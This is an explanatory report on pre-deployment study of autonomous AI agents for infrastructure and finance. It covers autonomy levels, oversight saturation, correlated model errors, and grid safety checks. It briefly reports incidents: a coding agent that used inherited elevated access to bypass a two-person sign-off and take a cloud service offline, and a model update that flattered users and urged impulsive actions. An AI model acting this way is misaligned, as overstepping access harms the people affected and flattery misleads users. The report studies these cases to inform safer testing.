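# Studying autonomous AI before it runs infrastructure, healthcare, finance and environmental management

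## What autonomous agents are and what operating at scale means

An AI agent is a computer system, built on an AI model, that works through a task by repeatedly planning, acting through software tools and observing the result. Its autonomy is how far it can decide and act without a person's approval. Agents already write software, answer customers and process documents for many companies, and they are now entering services where a mistake can injure people, cut off a supply or move market prices. Researchers can use simulations and small trials to study how agents behave before large numbers of them run such services, instead of learning from accidents afterwards.

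### The loop and the parts around the model

Suppose a manager at a water company asks an agent to lower the overnight pressure at one pumping station. Software around the model, which engineers call the harness, passes the request to the model along with a list of available tools. The model produces a short plan and a command to fetch last month's pressure readings. The harness runs the command and feeds the readings back to the model. On the next pass, the model might produce a command to check the maintenance calendar, and after that a command to write the new pressure into the control system. The model only produces output, usually text, and the harness turns some of that text into the action that changes the pump's speed.

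*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent only if it has this loop. The framework, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, also cautions that saying an agent "plans" means only that it produces outputs people would associate with planning if a human had produced them. The word does not imply understanding or intent.

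Besides the model, an agent has tools that let it, for example, query a database, use a payment service or send commands to a control system. Memory is typically a file or database where the agent stores notes for later sessions. At an approval point, the harness holds back certain commands until a person agrees to them. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes permissions that a user sets for each action (always allow, needs approval, block) and a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start instead of each step. Anthropic also points out that attackers can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. Good test results for a model are therefore weak evidence about any particular agent built on it.

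A conventional pressure controller also senses and acts in a loop, but an engineer wrote its rules and can work out beforehand what it will do for any reading. An agent built on a language model composes its own sequence of steps, and the same input can produce different outputs, as Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva note in a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Ordinary risk assessment starts from a full list of what the system will do. No such list exists for an agent with a broad remit, and Reid and colleagues say that many projects stall at the experimental stage because assessors will not sign off on behaviour they cannot characterise. Even fixed rules do not guarantee that a system as a whole will be predictable. Conventional trading algorithms contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

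Definitions of "agent" vary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, includes only systems that can do most tasks independently while relying on a person for critical decisions. Such different definitions make it hard to compare figures for how many agents are in use or how often they fail.

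### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. Four levels are enough for the pumping station.

| Degree | What the agent does with the request | What happens if the supervisor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
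| Advises | Recommends a new pressure; a person enters it | The pressure stays as it was |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the command and waits | The pressure stays as it was |
| Acts unless stopped | Announces the change, waits ten minutes, sends the command | The pressure changes |
| Acts alone | Sends the command and records it | The pressure has already changed |

A distracted supervisor who doesn't respond delays the work if the agent needs approval to act, but lets a mistake through if the agent acts unless stopped.

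The same model can operate at different levels of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) shows this by holding the model, tools and request constant and varying only the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. It also distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out intentional actions, which depends partly on the tools available. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and little agency. Designers can set autonomy separately for each agent and type of situation. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) does this in an industrial prototype with suggestion, approval and automatic modes, reserving the automatic mode for reversible actions. However, this setting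 is the only thing in the prototype that sends dangerous actions to a human dispatcher, since the independent layer of safety rules has been designed but not implemented.

An agent's autonomy in practice can also differ from its official setting. If its supervisor approves everything, the agent is in effect acting alone. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose five tiers for banks, from read-only tools to agents that act without real-time approval. They argue that an institution's claim to a tier fails if its logs show that people approve by reflex.

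In Anthropic's coding tool, newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible for programmers, who can usually undo a bad edit, but it is much less clear that the habit would be safe in a control room.

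Keeping autonomy low does not by itself prevent failures. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 695 publicly documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure between people and agents, and found all 12 at both low and high autonomy. The failures differed across autonomy levels in how far they reached and whether anyone could undo them. In one high-autonomy case, an Amazon coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, affecting people who had never dealt with the agent. Public incident collections favour failures that reach the press, so the study shows what can go wrong but not how often.

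### Three senses of scale

"Operating at scale" can mean three things, each with its own kind of failure: agents take many actions, many copies of one agent are running, or agents belonging to many owners affect one another.

Agents operating at scale can take more actions than people can supervise. An agent that makes a serious error once in 10,000 actions will average five a day if it takes 50,000 actions a day, and someone has to find them. Reid and colleagues call the result oversight saturation, in which reviewers come to over-trust the output, tire of approval requests and eventually lose the skill to judge them. Even a small percentage can amount to many actions. Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls, and 0.8% were classed as apparently irreversible. That is about 8,000 actions, though some may have been simulated. Users are also delegating longer tasks.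 According to Wharton Human-AI Research's *From Asking to Doing*, the share of OpenAI Codex users who delegate a task worth a full working day has grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026.

Agents that run on the same model share its flaws. Suppose one agent sets the pressure and another checks it, and each overlooks a faulty sensor one time in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both overlook it one time in ten thousand. If both run on the same model and a shared blind spot causes the errors, both overlook it one time in a hundred and the checker adds nothing. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The cause can also lie outside the model. Hsu and colleagues describe a credential template that grants too much access, which would put the same fault into every agent on a company's platform, while an assessment of any single agent could miss it.

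Buying models from different suppliers protects against shared errors less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance when a question has few options, but independent errors would match less often.

When agents belong to many owners, the owners' aims conflict and nobody has authority over the whole system. Reid and colleagues imagine shopping agents that all respond to one energy seller's price cut, switch together, push the price up and then leave together for the next seller, even though each agent has done what its owner asked. Failures between agents, which experiments with interacting agents try to provoke, can also occur inside one company, but there one party can see all the records and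 stop everything.

### Who could test the complete system

Reid and colleagues base their August 2026 framework on this difference in authority. They sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, so it could test the complete system. It can assemble all the agents in an isolated environment, in the configuration it means to use, and inject faults such as a delayed reading, a corrupted message or an agent that stops responding. Testing the system well is difficult because the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, identical starting points lead to different outcomes, and the agents adapt to one another as they run.

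In federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from a marketplace operator. Reid and colleagues compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because two national systems follow one international framework. No participant can put a competitor's agents into its own laboratory, so they have to test the whole system together, which they can do only if their rules provide a shared test environment. Otherwise, each can build stand-ins for the others' agents, but the results are only as good as its guesses about how those agents behave. A 2025 SIPRI essay found no framework that required or enabled AI laboratories to test their agents against each other, and proposed neutral sandboxes. Reid and colleagues report that several initiatives are now developing such environments.

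In open environments, agents meet unknown counterparties, and nobody governs the whole system or can test it. An organisation that deploys an agent can restrict what its own agent is able to do, attack it as a hostile stranger would, and check its behaviour for drift against an internal baseline. Even a good test becomes outdated as conditions change. For example, a booking agent that passed among a handful of rivals may face dozens six months later.

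An organisation's own deployment decisions do not always determine its tier, although Reid and colleagues say they do. As one of their own cautions makes clear, when a customer or supplier starts using an agent to deal with a company's agent, the system gains an agent that the company does not govern. A utility could therefore test everything it owns and still miss part of the system.

### What an agent can do and what it does

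A capability test measures whether an agent can do something, usually under favourable conditions. A behavioural study measures what the agent does under the conditions of use, and how often, which Reid and colleagues call its propensity. For the pumping station, a capability test would establish whether the agent can calculate a suitable pressure. A behavioural study would show what it does when a sensor stops reporting, when the request conflicts with a maintenance note, or when the request changes after the agent has handled the same one correctly a thousand times.

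*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the study of AI agents' behaviour should be a science in its own right. This science would use systematic observation, interventions that test a hypothesis by changing one feature of the situation to see whether the behaviour changes, and theory to interpret the results. The paper argues that behaviour comes from the model together with its tools, memory, surroundings and history, so inspecting the model alone is not enough to explain it.

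The two kinds of measurement can give very different numbers. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In actual use, Anthropic found that 99.9% of turns in its coding tool ended within about 42 minutes. The figures are not directly comparable, and neither can replace the other, because the first measures task difficulty and the second measures running time. Capability is also easier to test than behaviour when the conditions of use are unknown. Reid and colleagues expect evaluators to rely more on capability tests as those conditions become less certain, so evidence about behaviour is likely to be scarcest in open environments.

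Pre-deployment study is research on an agent's behaviour before wide use, and it ranges from simulation to small supervised trials. Developers now rely mostly on fixed benchmarks. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) calls for much more pre-deployment study, using isolated test environments, deliberate attacks and long-running studies, including randomised controlled trials.

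Safety assurance is the work of turning such research into justified confidence that a particular deployment is safe enough for a stated use. Its usual product is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence behind it. The proposal from Hsu and colleagues shows how narrow a testable claim has to be. They describe the scope of a deployment *D* as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where *T* is the autonomy tier, *O* the conditions of operation, *A⁺* and *A⁻* the permitted and prohibited kinds of action, and *C* the controls that contain the agent. For the pumping station, *T* might be action after approval, *O* one station between midnight and five, *A⁺* reading sensors and setting pressure within a fixed range, *A⁻* anything to do with chemical dosing, and *C* a software limit that rejects values outside the range. Each part can prove false. If the agent's credentials would let it change the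 dosing, the claim fails even if it has never done so.

Hsu and colleagues wrote for finance, but think experts in other fields could adapt the approach by reworking the details. Their paper is still a working draft, and nobody yet knows how well these profiles would predict trouble. Under one of its rules, which matters for any pre-deployment study, a new model version, an added tool or wider credentials can void the claim, and the organisation may then have to repeat some or all of the tests.

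## The case for studying agents before wide use, and the case against waiting

The case for studying agents before wide use rests on five premises: some harms are irreversible; agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together; copies of one model can fail at the same moment; agents can act faster than people can intervene; and organisations that have come to depend on agents find it very hard to go back. If these premises are true, researchers should look for faults while few people are at risk, rather than leave them to be discovered through accidents. Critics accept much of this argument but still object to waiting, because delay also harms people and some faults appear only in real use.

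### Irreversible harm, combinations and shared faults

A water company can correct a wrong pressure setting in minutes, but it cannot undo an injury. The case for studying agents before wide use depends partly on how many of their actions could cause such irreversible harm. Anthropic reports that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, and its example is an email to a customer, so many of these actions may be merely embarrassing. Nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Concern about irreversible harm therefore applies to a small share of what agents did in early 2026. That should not reassure people running a control room much, and Anthropic expects riskier uses to grow as agents spread beyond software. An organisation deploying agents could list the actions it would be unable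 to reverse and study those first.

Harmful combinations of actions are harder to list. Suppose two agents that have passed their tests each run a pumping station. One night both lower the pressure within their permitted range, and on the hill between the stations it drops below what the fire hydrants need. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, warn that seemingly safe operations can also combine harmfully within a single agent.

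Something similar can happen when a developer updates a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have tipped the model toward sycophancy when combined. Such cases show that components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, but not how often this happens. They are a good reason to test the assembled system, though a simulator will reveal a fault like the hydrant problem only if its designers included the conditions that cause it, in that case the hill.

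The evidence that models fail together is stronger, because researchers have measured how often they do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, calculated that random guessing would have produced 33% agreement on wrong answers, compared with the 60% that Reid and colleagues cite. On a second set of multiple-choice questions, agreement was 42%, against 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Copies of a single model overlap even more. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on one model bet on the answers to questions. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and their market was no more accurate than one agent working alone.

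People share blind spots too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers wrote the same program without communicating. Their versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. A fair comparison for a fleet of identical agents is therefore a workforce that learned from the same manual. Mixing models also gives some protection. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which five programs written by different models decided by majority vote. Voting improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs' errors had been independent, but that smaller gain may still be worth having.

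### Speed and dependence

In Anthropic's coding tool, the agent typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops, so a supervisor who looks away for a minute may return to a finished change. Anthropic also found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. However, the agent stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

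How much an agent's speed matters depends on what it controls. A large reservoir takes hours to drain, and a conventional pressure limiter can react faster than either the agent or its supervisor. Speed matters most where damage is complete before anyone notices and no independent limit prevents it.

Noticing that an AI system is misbehaving can take longer than stopping it. On a Friday, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made its model flatter users. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving. On Monday it began a full return to the old version, which took about 24 hours and was the only part of the process that an instant off switch would have shortened.

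OpenAI could go back because the old version still existed, but a utility that has dismissed its night operators has nothing comparable to restore. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) make this kind of dependence central to *Load-Bearing*, a paper the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 3 December. They describe AI as becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, transport safety and communications networks. AI in turn needs power, water and telecommunications. As AI gradually replaces workers, they expect people to have fewer opportunities to step in or reverse course.

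Pendleton and colleagues conclude that time is running out for inexpensive fixes, and they want governments and companies to adopt protective measures before AI is so embedded in infrastructure that fixing problems becomes difficult and prohibitively expensive. They cite the precedent of utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The comparison supports the claim that late repairs cost more. But utilities have kept operating through three decades of late repairs, so waiting may make fixes steadily more expensive without making them impossible.

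When harms can spread, waiting can leave it too late to act. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares the problem to a pandemic, in which border closures work best before anyone has complete information and may achieve little once the disease is everywhere. Regulators could likewise need to act on a flaw in a widely used trading tool before the losses are visible, though they probably would not need to do so for a flaw in one station's maintenance schedule.

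### An argument for a ceiling on autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents at all, meaning systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. They reviewed agent products, industry surveys and research, and sorted the claimed benefits and risks under values such as safety, privacy and efficiency. They then considered how each would change across five levels of autonomy. The levels range from a model that has no influence over what the program does next to one that creates and runs new code.

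Mitchell and colleagues find that as AI agents become more autonomous, the risks to safety, security and privacy rise, while both the benefits and the risks grow for efficiency and assistance. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy and prefer systems that leave people some control. In 1980, for example, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by checking one warning system against another. Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could help correct human error and irrationality, and some hope that artificial general intelligence would solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such a system too.

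They identify ways harm could occur but do not measure accident rates. Their argument is broadly consistent with the incident study by Wang and colleagues, in which the consequences of failure varied with autonomy. Their proposed ceiling is also unclear. The table of levels puts any model that creates and executes code at the top, which would include an ordinary coding agent in a sealed workspace. In the text, however, they object only to code that goes beyond predefined constraints.

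The narrower version is more persuasive, and it makes testing easier, since no tester can list the tools an agent might later write for itself. But it cannot replace testing, because an agent limited to a fixed set of pump commands would fall well below the ceiling and could still cut off a town's water.

### The case against waiting

If an agent would prevent 100 deaths a year across a hospital network, delaying its use for a six-month study would allow about 50 preventable deaths, and no database of AI incidents would record them. *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* makes the general point that failing to innovate can also be irresponsible. The objection to waiting is especially strong where the existing service is poor.

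However, the 100 lives are a forecast until someone studies the agent, and a study tests the promised benefit as well as the risk. Some patients can also benefit during the study if the agent advises and clinicians decide, although untested advice can do harm.

A deeper objection to waiting is that an agent's most important behaviour cannot appear before wide use. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that while a technology is young enough to control easily, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, and that by the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". A laboratory has no customers who have spent a year learning to exploit an agent, and no operators who have stopped checking its work because it is usually right. On this view, a long study before deployment mostly shows how an agent behaves before people rely on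 it.

Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the remedies. He recommended decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply, several technical options instead of one, and small units instead of a few large ones. He also wanted a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves mistaken. For the water company, that would mean starting with one station that has a trained operator and working manual controls.

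His account of what makes a technology inflexible gives the critics some support. The causes he listed were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, as in nuclear power. A company that rents an agent has few of these problems, so the agent should be easier to withdraw than a reactor. Withdrawal becomes harder later if the company stops training people to do the work, though it can delay this by keeping its staff in practice.

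Models also change faster than researchers can finish studying them. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) explains that lawyers use the term "pacing problem" for legal institutions' failure to keep up with technology. Researchers face a version of the same problem. OpenAI made five major updates to the model behind ChatGPT in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. At that rate, a six-month study would end two updates behind. Under the rule that Hsu and colleagues propose for banks, a new version could void the study's result.

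A deploying organisation can keep the version it tested for as long as the supplier supports it. The scenarios, simulator and pass marks can be reused for later models, so repeating a study should cost much less than doing the first. Some findings may also apply to later models. For instance, whether operators lose their skills probably depends more on how a manager has arranged their work than on the model's version. Findings about the model's own errors go out of date much sooner, and for those the objection holds unless organisations can retest almost as quickly as suppliers release updates.

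Many developers would rather learn through gradual release. OpenAI argues in *How we think about safety and alignment* that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" as long as AI improves in steps small enough that lessons from one system apply to the next. It accepts that some future models may be too risky for gradual release and says it may restrict them to trusted users or constrained settings.

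OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides good evidence for studying agents before wide use. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. Running those tests for more months might well have found nothing. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

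The flattering update is evidence that a small release can also mislead. OpenAI had tested it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, as people often like flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update to everyone. A gradual release reveals only the problems that someone is checking for. It can also miss faults that arise when many agents interact, because only a few are running. The people bearing the risk of an infrastructure trial may also never have agreed to it, since a household cannot easily opt out of its water supply.

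OpenAI concluded in 2026 that developers should combine pre-deployment tests with limited, monitored use and the ability to pause or roll back. This approach largely removes the need to choose between study and release. The remaining dispute is about how much evidence should come before an agent's first real action, and who can stop developers from expanding use afterwards.

Regulators face a similar decision about when to write rules. Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* recommends that policymakers gather evidence before adopting prescriptive regulations. The organisation, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, favours sandboxes and testbeds in which developers try new systems under regulatory supervision. The report lists 12 main research questions and 45 narrower ones, because too little is known about how people will use agents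 or what the effects will be.

Studying agents before writing rules for them avoids fixing early guesses in law, but it only works if there is time. When Partnership on AI was writing, reliability and security problems were holding back adoption. By contrast, in December 2026 Pendleton and colleagues described adoption moving faster than safeguards. A regulator could require evidence from any organisation that wants to give an agent control of a vital service, without prescribing how the agent must work.

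### When a study is worth the delay

An illustrative sum shows what the two sides need to estimate. Suppose that studying an agent delays its use and so costs 50 units of forgone benefit. There is a 5% chance that the agent has a serious hidden fault, and the study would find such a fault 60% of the time. If the fault would cost *L* units in wide use, and the company can fix it for free once it knows, the study is worthwhile when

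0.05 × 0.60 × *L* > 50, or *L* > 1,667 (approximately).

If a fault would cost 1,000 units, the study saves 30 on average and costs 50, so the company should release the agent without it. If the fault would cost 5,000, the study saves 150 and is worth doing. The break-even point is a fault costing about 1,667 units, but this depends heavily on the guesses. If the study finds the fault only 20% of the time, the break-even point rises to 5,000. Large losses are more likely when many companies use the same model. If ten utilities fail in the same hour, they cannot lend one another repair crews, so the total damage may be more than ten times that of one failure.

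Suppose we also run a small pilot at one station. It costs 5 units, finds the fault 30% of the time, and causes 1% of the full loss when it does. We assume the pilot and the study miss faults independently. The table gives each plan's average total cost, including forgone benefit and expected damage.

| Full loss from the fault | Release now | Pilot, then release | Study, then release | Pilot, study, then release |
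|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 12 | 54 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 70 | 68 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 181 | 150 | 125 |

The pilot is worth running whenever the loss from a hidden fault would exceed about 337 units, so for a loss of 1,000 units, starting with the pilot is clearly better than releasing at once or running the full study. If the pilot finds nothing, the chance of a hidden fault falls from 5% to about 3.6%, and the full study is then worthwhile only for losses above about 2,345 units. For those larger losses, the best plan is to run both.

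These results depend on the pilot's damage staying small. If a fault at one station could contaminate the whole city's supply, it could do as much damage in the pilot as after full release, so the company would need to look for it in a simulator first.

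## Electricity, water and other physical infrastructure

Power and water utilities mostly use AI for forecasts, inspections and advice, but researchers are building agents that propose control actions. Many of their designs rely on a software check that predicts what a command would do and blocks it if the result looks unsafe. A fault in a small trial stays small only if something stops it before it reaches the equipment, and that would often be this check. In simulations published in November 2026, one such check approved 95% of unsafe requests because corrupted data had misled it in the same way as the agent that made them.

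### One decision from sensor to equipment

On a sunny day, solar panels can push the voltage on a local network too high, so the operator caps the power they may export. An AI agent might be asked to raise the cap at three sites. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) studied this kind of decision in simulation.

Meters at the substation report voltage, and sensors on the network report power flows. The solar sites report their output, often through the manufacturer's cloud service. Most points on a local network have no live sensor, so the operator's software fills the gaps with forecasts of customers' demand. In Xia's simulation, these forecasts are typically wrong by about 30%. A program called a state estimator combines these figures with records of the network's wiring to calculate the most likely voltage at every point.

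The agent uses the estimate to choose a new cap. A safety check then tests the new cap on a digital twin, a computer model of this particular network kept up to date with its data. If the predicted voltages stay within limits, the command goes to each site's inverter, the device that feeds the panels' power into the grid. The inverter raises its output, which raises the voltage. An agent at a water company would follow similar steps, using pressure sensors, a hydraulic model and a pump.

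Engineers locate these steps using the Purdue model, which arranges an organisation's equipment and computers in levels, from field devices at the bottom to office networks at the top. The table's third column lists established and potential AI uses from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the United States.

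| Purdue level | What is there | AI uses | Part in the solar decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, pumps, valves, switches | Source of training data | Sensors measure voltage |
| 1: local controllers | Automatic regulation of one process | Small models that detect anomalies or balance loads | The inverter's controller applies the new cap |
| 2: local supervision | Control screens and systems that collect readings and send commands | Early warning of equipment faults | Readings go up, the command goes down |
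| 3: site-wide supervision | Historical data and tools for the whole operation | Maintenance predictions, recommendations to operators | State estimate, agent's proposal, safety check |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company planning and data analysis | Language models and agents for office work, threat detection | None needed |

According to CISA, predictive models trained for one job typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the control network. The proposed agents would bring language models much closer to the equipment. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes agents that could summarise alarms, change how much each generator produces or prepare a request to open a switch.

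### What utilities run in 2026

In September 2026 New York's utility regulator ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, because it did not know how widely they were using it. The uses it already knew of are mostly advisory. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* (2026) reports that Consolidated Edison uses AI in customer service, inspection and mapping, and to spot equipment problems early. The New York Power Authority analyses drone data to decide where to cut back vegetation. National Grid has a system that helps find spare connection capacity for large customers.

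Wrong advice can still be expensive. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's public power and water utility, is adopting a Google weather model to improve its demand forecasts. Its finance chief said a one-degree forecasting error can shift demand by about 100 megawatts, and buying emergency power to cover a shortfall could cost up to $100,000 an hour. The utility also plans to have agents carry out multi-step processes autonomously, but declined to say which ones.

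Some software already comes closer to controlling infrastructure. Utilities use deep learning to manage demand response, in which customers use less electricity when the grid is short of power. Emerald AI sells a system that turns a utility's request into reductions in a data centre's load. The utility and the data centre agree beforehand how large, long and frequent the reductions may be, and the data centre sets minimum levels to protect its critical work. None of these examples involves a language-model agent operating grid equipment by itself.

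*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi) presents an alarm assistant from the National Laboratory of the Rockies that runs an AI model on local computers.

Two things slow utilities' move from taking advice from AI to giving it control. Utilities often isolate the systems tied to critical infrastructure, according to *AI for Utilities*, an opinion piece in POWER Magazine by an investor in the sector. Many also keep poor records of what their AI does. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. A utility that can't do this would learn little from a pilot that went wrong.

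### Physical risks

Automatic protection has to disconnect a short-circuited power line in a fraction of a second, while a language model may need several seconds to write one command. CISA warns that AI systems may miss control equipment's strict timing requirements, and that sending data through a cloud service can add delay. Agents are therefore better suited to decisions that can wait for minutes, such as the solar cap, than to emergency protection.

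A failure can spread quickly even when the decision that caused it was made slowly. Suppose two parallel lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, together carry 120. If an agent opens one for maintenance, all 120 megawatts move to the other. That line overloads and disconnects, its load shifts to lines further away, and the outage may cascade across a region. CISA expects AI to increase this risk where it links actions more tightly. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* (2026) notes that large new customers, such as data centres and cryptocurrency mines, can change or drop their load so suddenly that operators struggle to respond.

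Models also drift, becoming less accurate as conditions move away from their training data. A demand model can drift gradually as households install solar panels, or fail abruptly in conditions absent from its training data. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) reports that demand during the Texas freeze of February 2021 reached 69 gigawatts, compared with 67 for an extreme winter peak and 57 for a typical one.

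Kroposki also notes that ordinary weather can set off large numbers of control-room alarms. AI could help sort them, but it can also add false ones. Suppose a fault detector checks 10,000 readings a day, one of which shows a real fault, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Operators then receive about 100 false alarms for each real one, even though the detector is right 99% of the time. CISA advises operators to compare a system's false alarms with how often real faults occur, and warns that false alarms can distract operators and cause further human errors.

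Operators who rely on AI may also lose the skill to run equipment manually, which would worsen the dependence that Pendleton and colleagues fear. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. For example, an operator at a pumping station may hear that a pump is running dry even if the software doesn't report it.

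### Testing and human involvement in the joint guidance

CISA recommends testing in stages:

1. Test the AI system on infrastructure built for testing. Simple simulations are useful early on because engineers can repeat them quickly.
2. Move to more realistic systems that are not in live use, including "hardware in the loop", where real controllers or devices respond to simulated conditions. Virtual controllers can speed up this stage when physical effects do not matter.
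3. Continue testing on the live system only after sufficient testing elsewhere.

The guidance is voluntary and does not define "sufficient" with a pass mark, a number of trials or a list of faults to inject. A utility could complete all three stages without testing the agent on false sensor data. Some of the necessary facilities are becoming available, however. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy released Stormbreaker, a testbed built with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for evaluating agents in industrial control environments.

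CISA advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI does change control settings, CISA says owners should require a person to step in under certain conditions, for example when a value crosses a safety threshold or another sensor gives a conflicting reading. It also concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment.

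The agencies prefer designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the network. They also want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and to do so when its performance falls below a set level.

### How good the proposals are

Even when a safety check blocks bad proposals, an agent still has to find good ones. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do useful engineering work on a grid by giving them a search problem. A standard 39-bus test network (a bus is a junction where lines, generators or customers connect) has 46 lines that could fail, so there are 1,035 possible pairs of failures. Each agent could run exact calculations for only 80 pairs and had to submit the 20 it considered most dangerous. The researchers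 repeated the task under eight sets of operating conditions.

GPT-5.5 found 30% of the 20 worst pairs of power lines on average, with wide variation between conditions. A simple script that tested the pairs already carrying the most power found 52%, and random choice found about 8%. The agents' tools included the script's ranking, so GPT-5.5 could have matched the script by working down that list. Three other language models did worse. One, Command-R, found 13% of the worst pairs but usually failed to submit its answer, which reduced its score to 2%.

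The agents could also adjust the generators in advance to make the failures less severe, but none of the language models did. A script that did so reduced the average severity of the 20 worst cases by 7.7%. The benchmark measures overloaded lines and islanding, where part of the network is cut off, but not voltage. Newer models may well score higher, but the comparison still matters for a utility because the alternative to an agent is often a cheap conventional program that engineers already understand.

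Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* that a language model should never be the source of a number. In their design, the model interprets the request and plans the work, trusted software does the calculation, and a separate check verifies the result before anyone sees it. When they used this approach to diagnose and repair failures on a simulated grid, the agent fixed 17 of 39 cases and cut total limit violations by 52.3%. It did not find a fix for the other 22, even though the calculations were sound.

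### Checks that trust the wrong data

Rafy's TwinGridShield applies the same division of labour to control commands. It tries each command on a digital twin and blocks any that would overload a line, cut off part of the network, exceed a generator's limits or disconnect too many customers. Rafy tested it on a small 14-bus network, using a program that proposed commands at random instead of a language model. In 500 trials that simulated an attack, the program proposed 421 unsafe commands. A check of the commands' format let all 421 through, a filter that searched for suspicious text let 210 through, and TwinGridShield let none through.

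That perfect score shows only that the program follows its own rules, because Rafy used the same grid model to decide which commands were unsafe and to run the check. The more useful test introduced differences between the check's model and the simulated grid. The table gives the share of unsafe commands that the check then approved.

| Difference between model and grid | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
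| Actual demand differs from the readings by up to this much | 1.9% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
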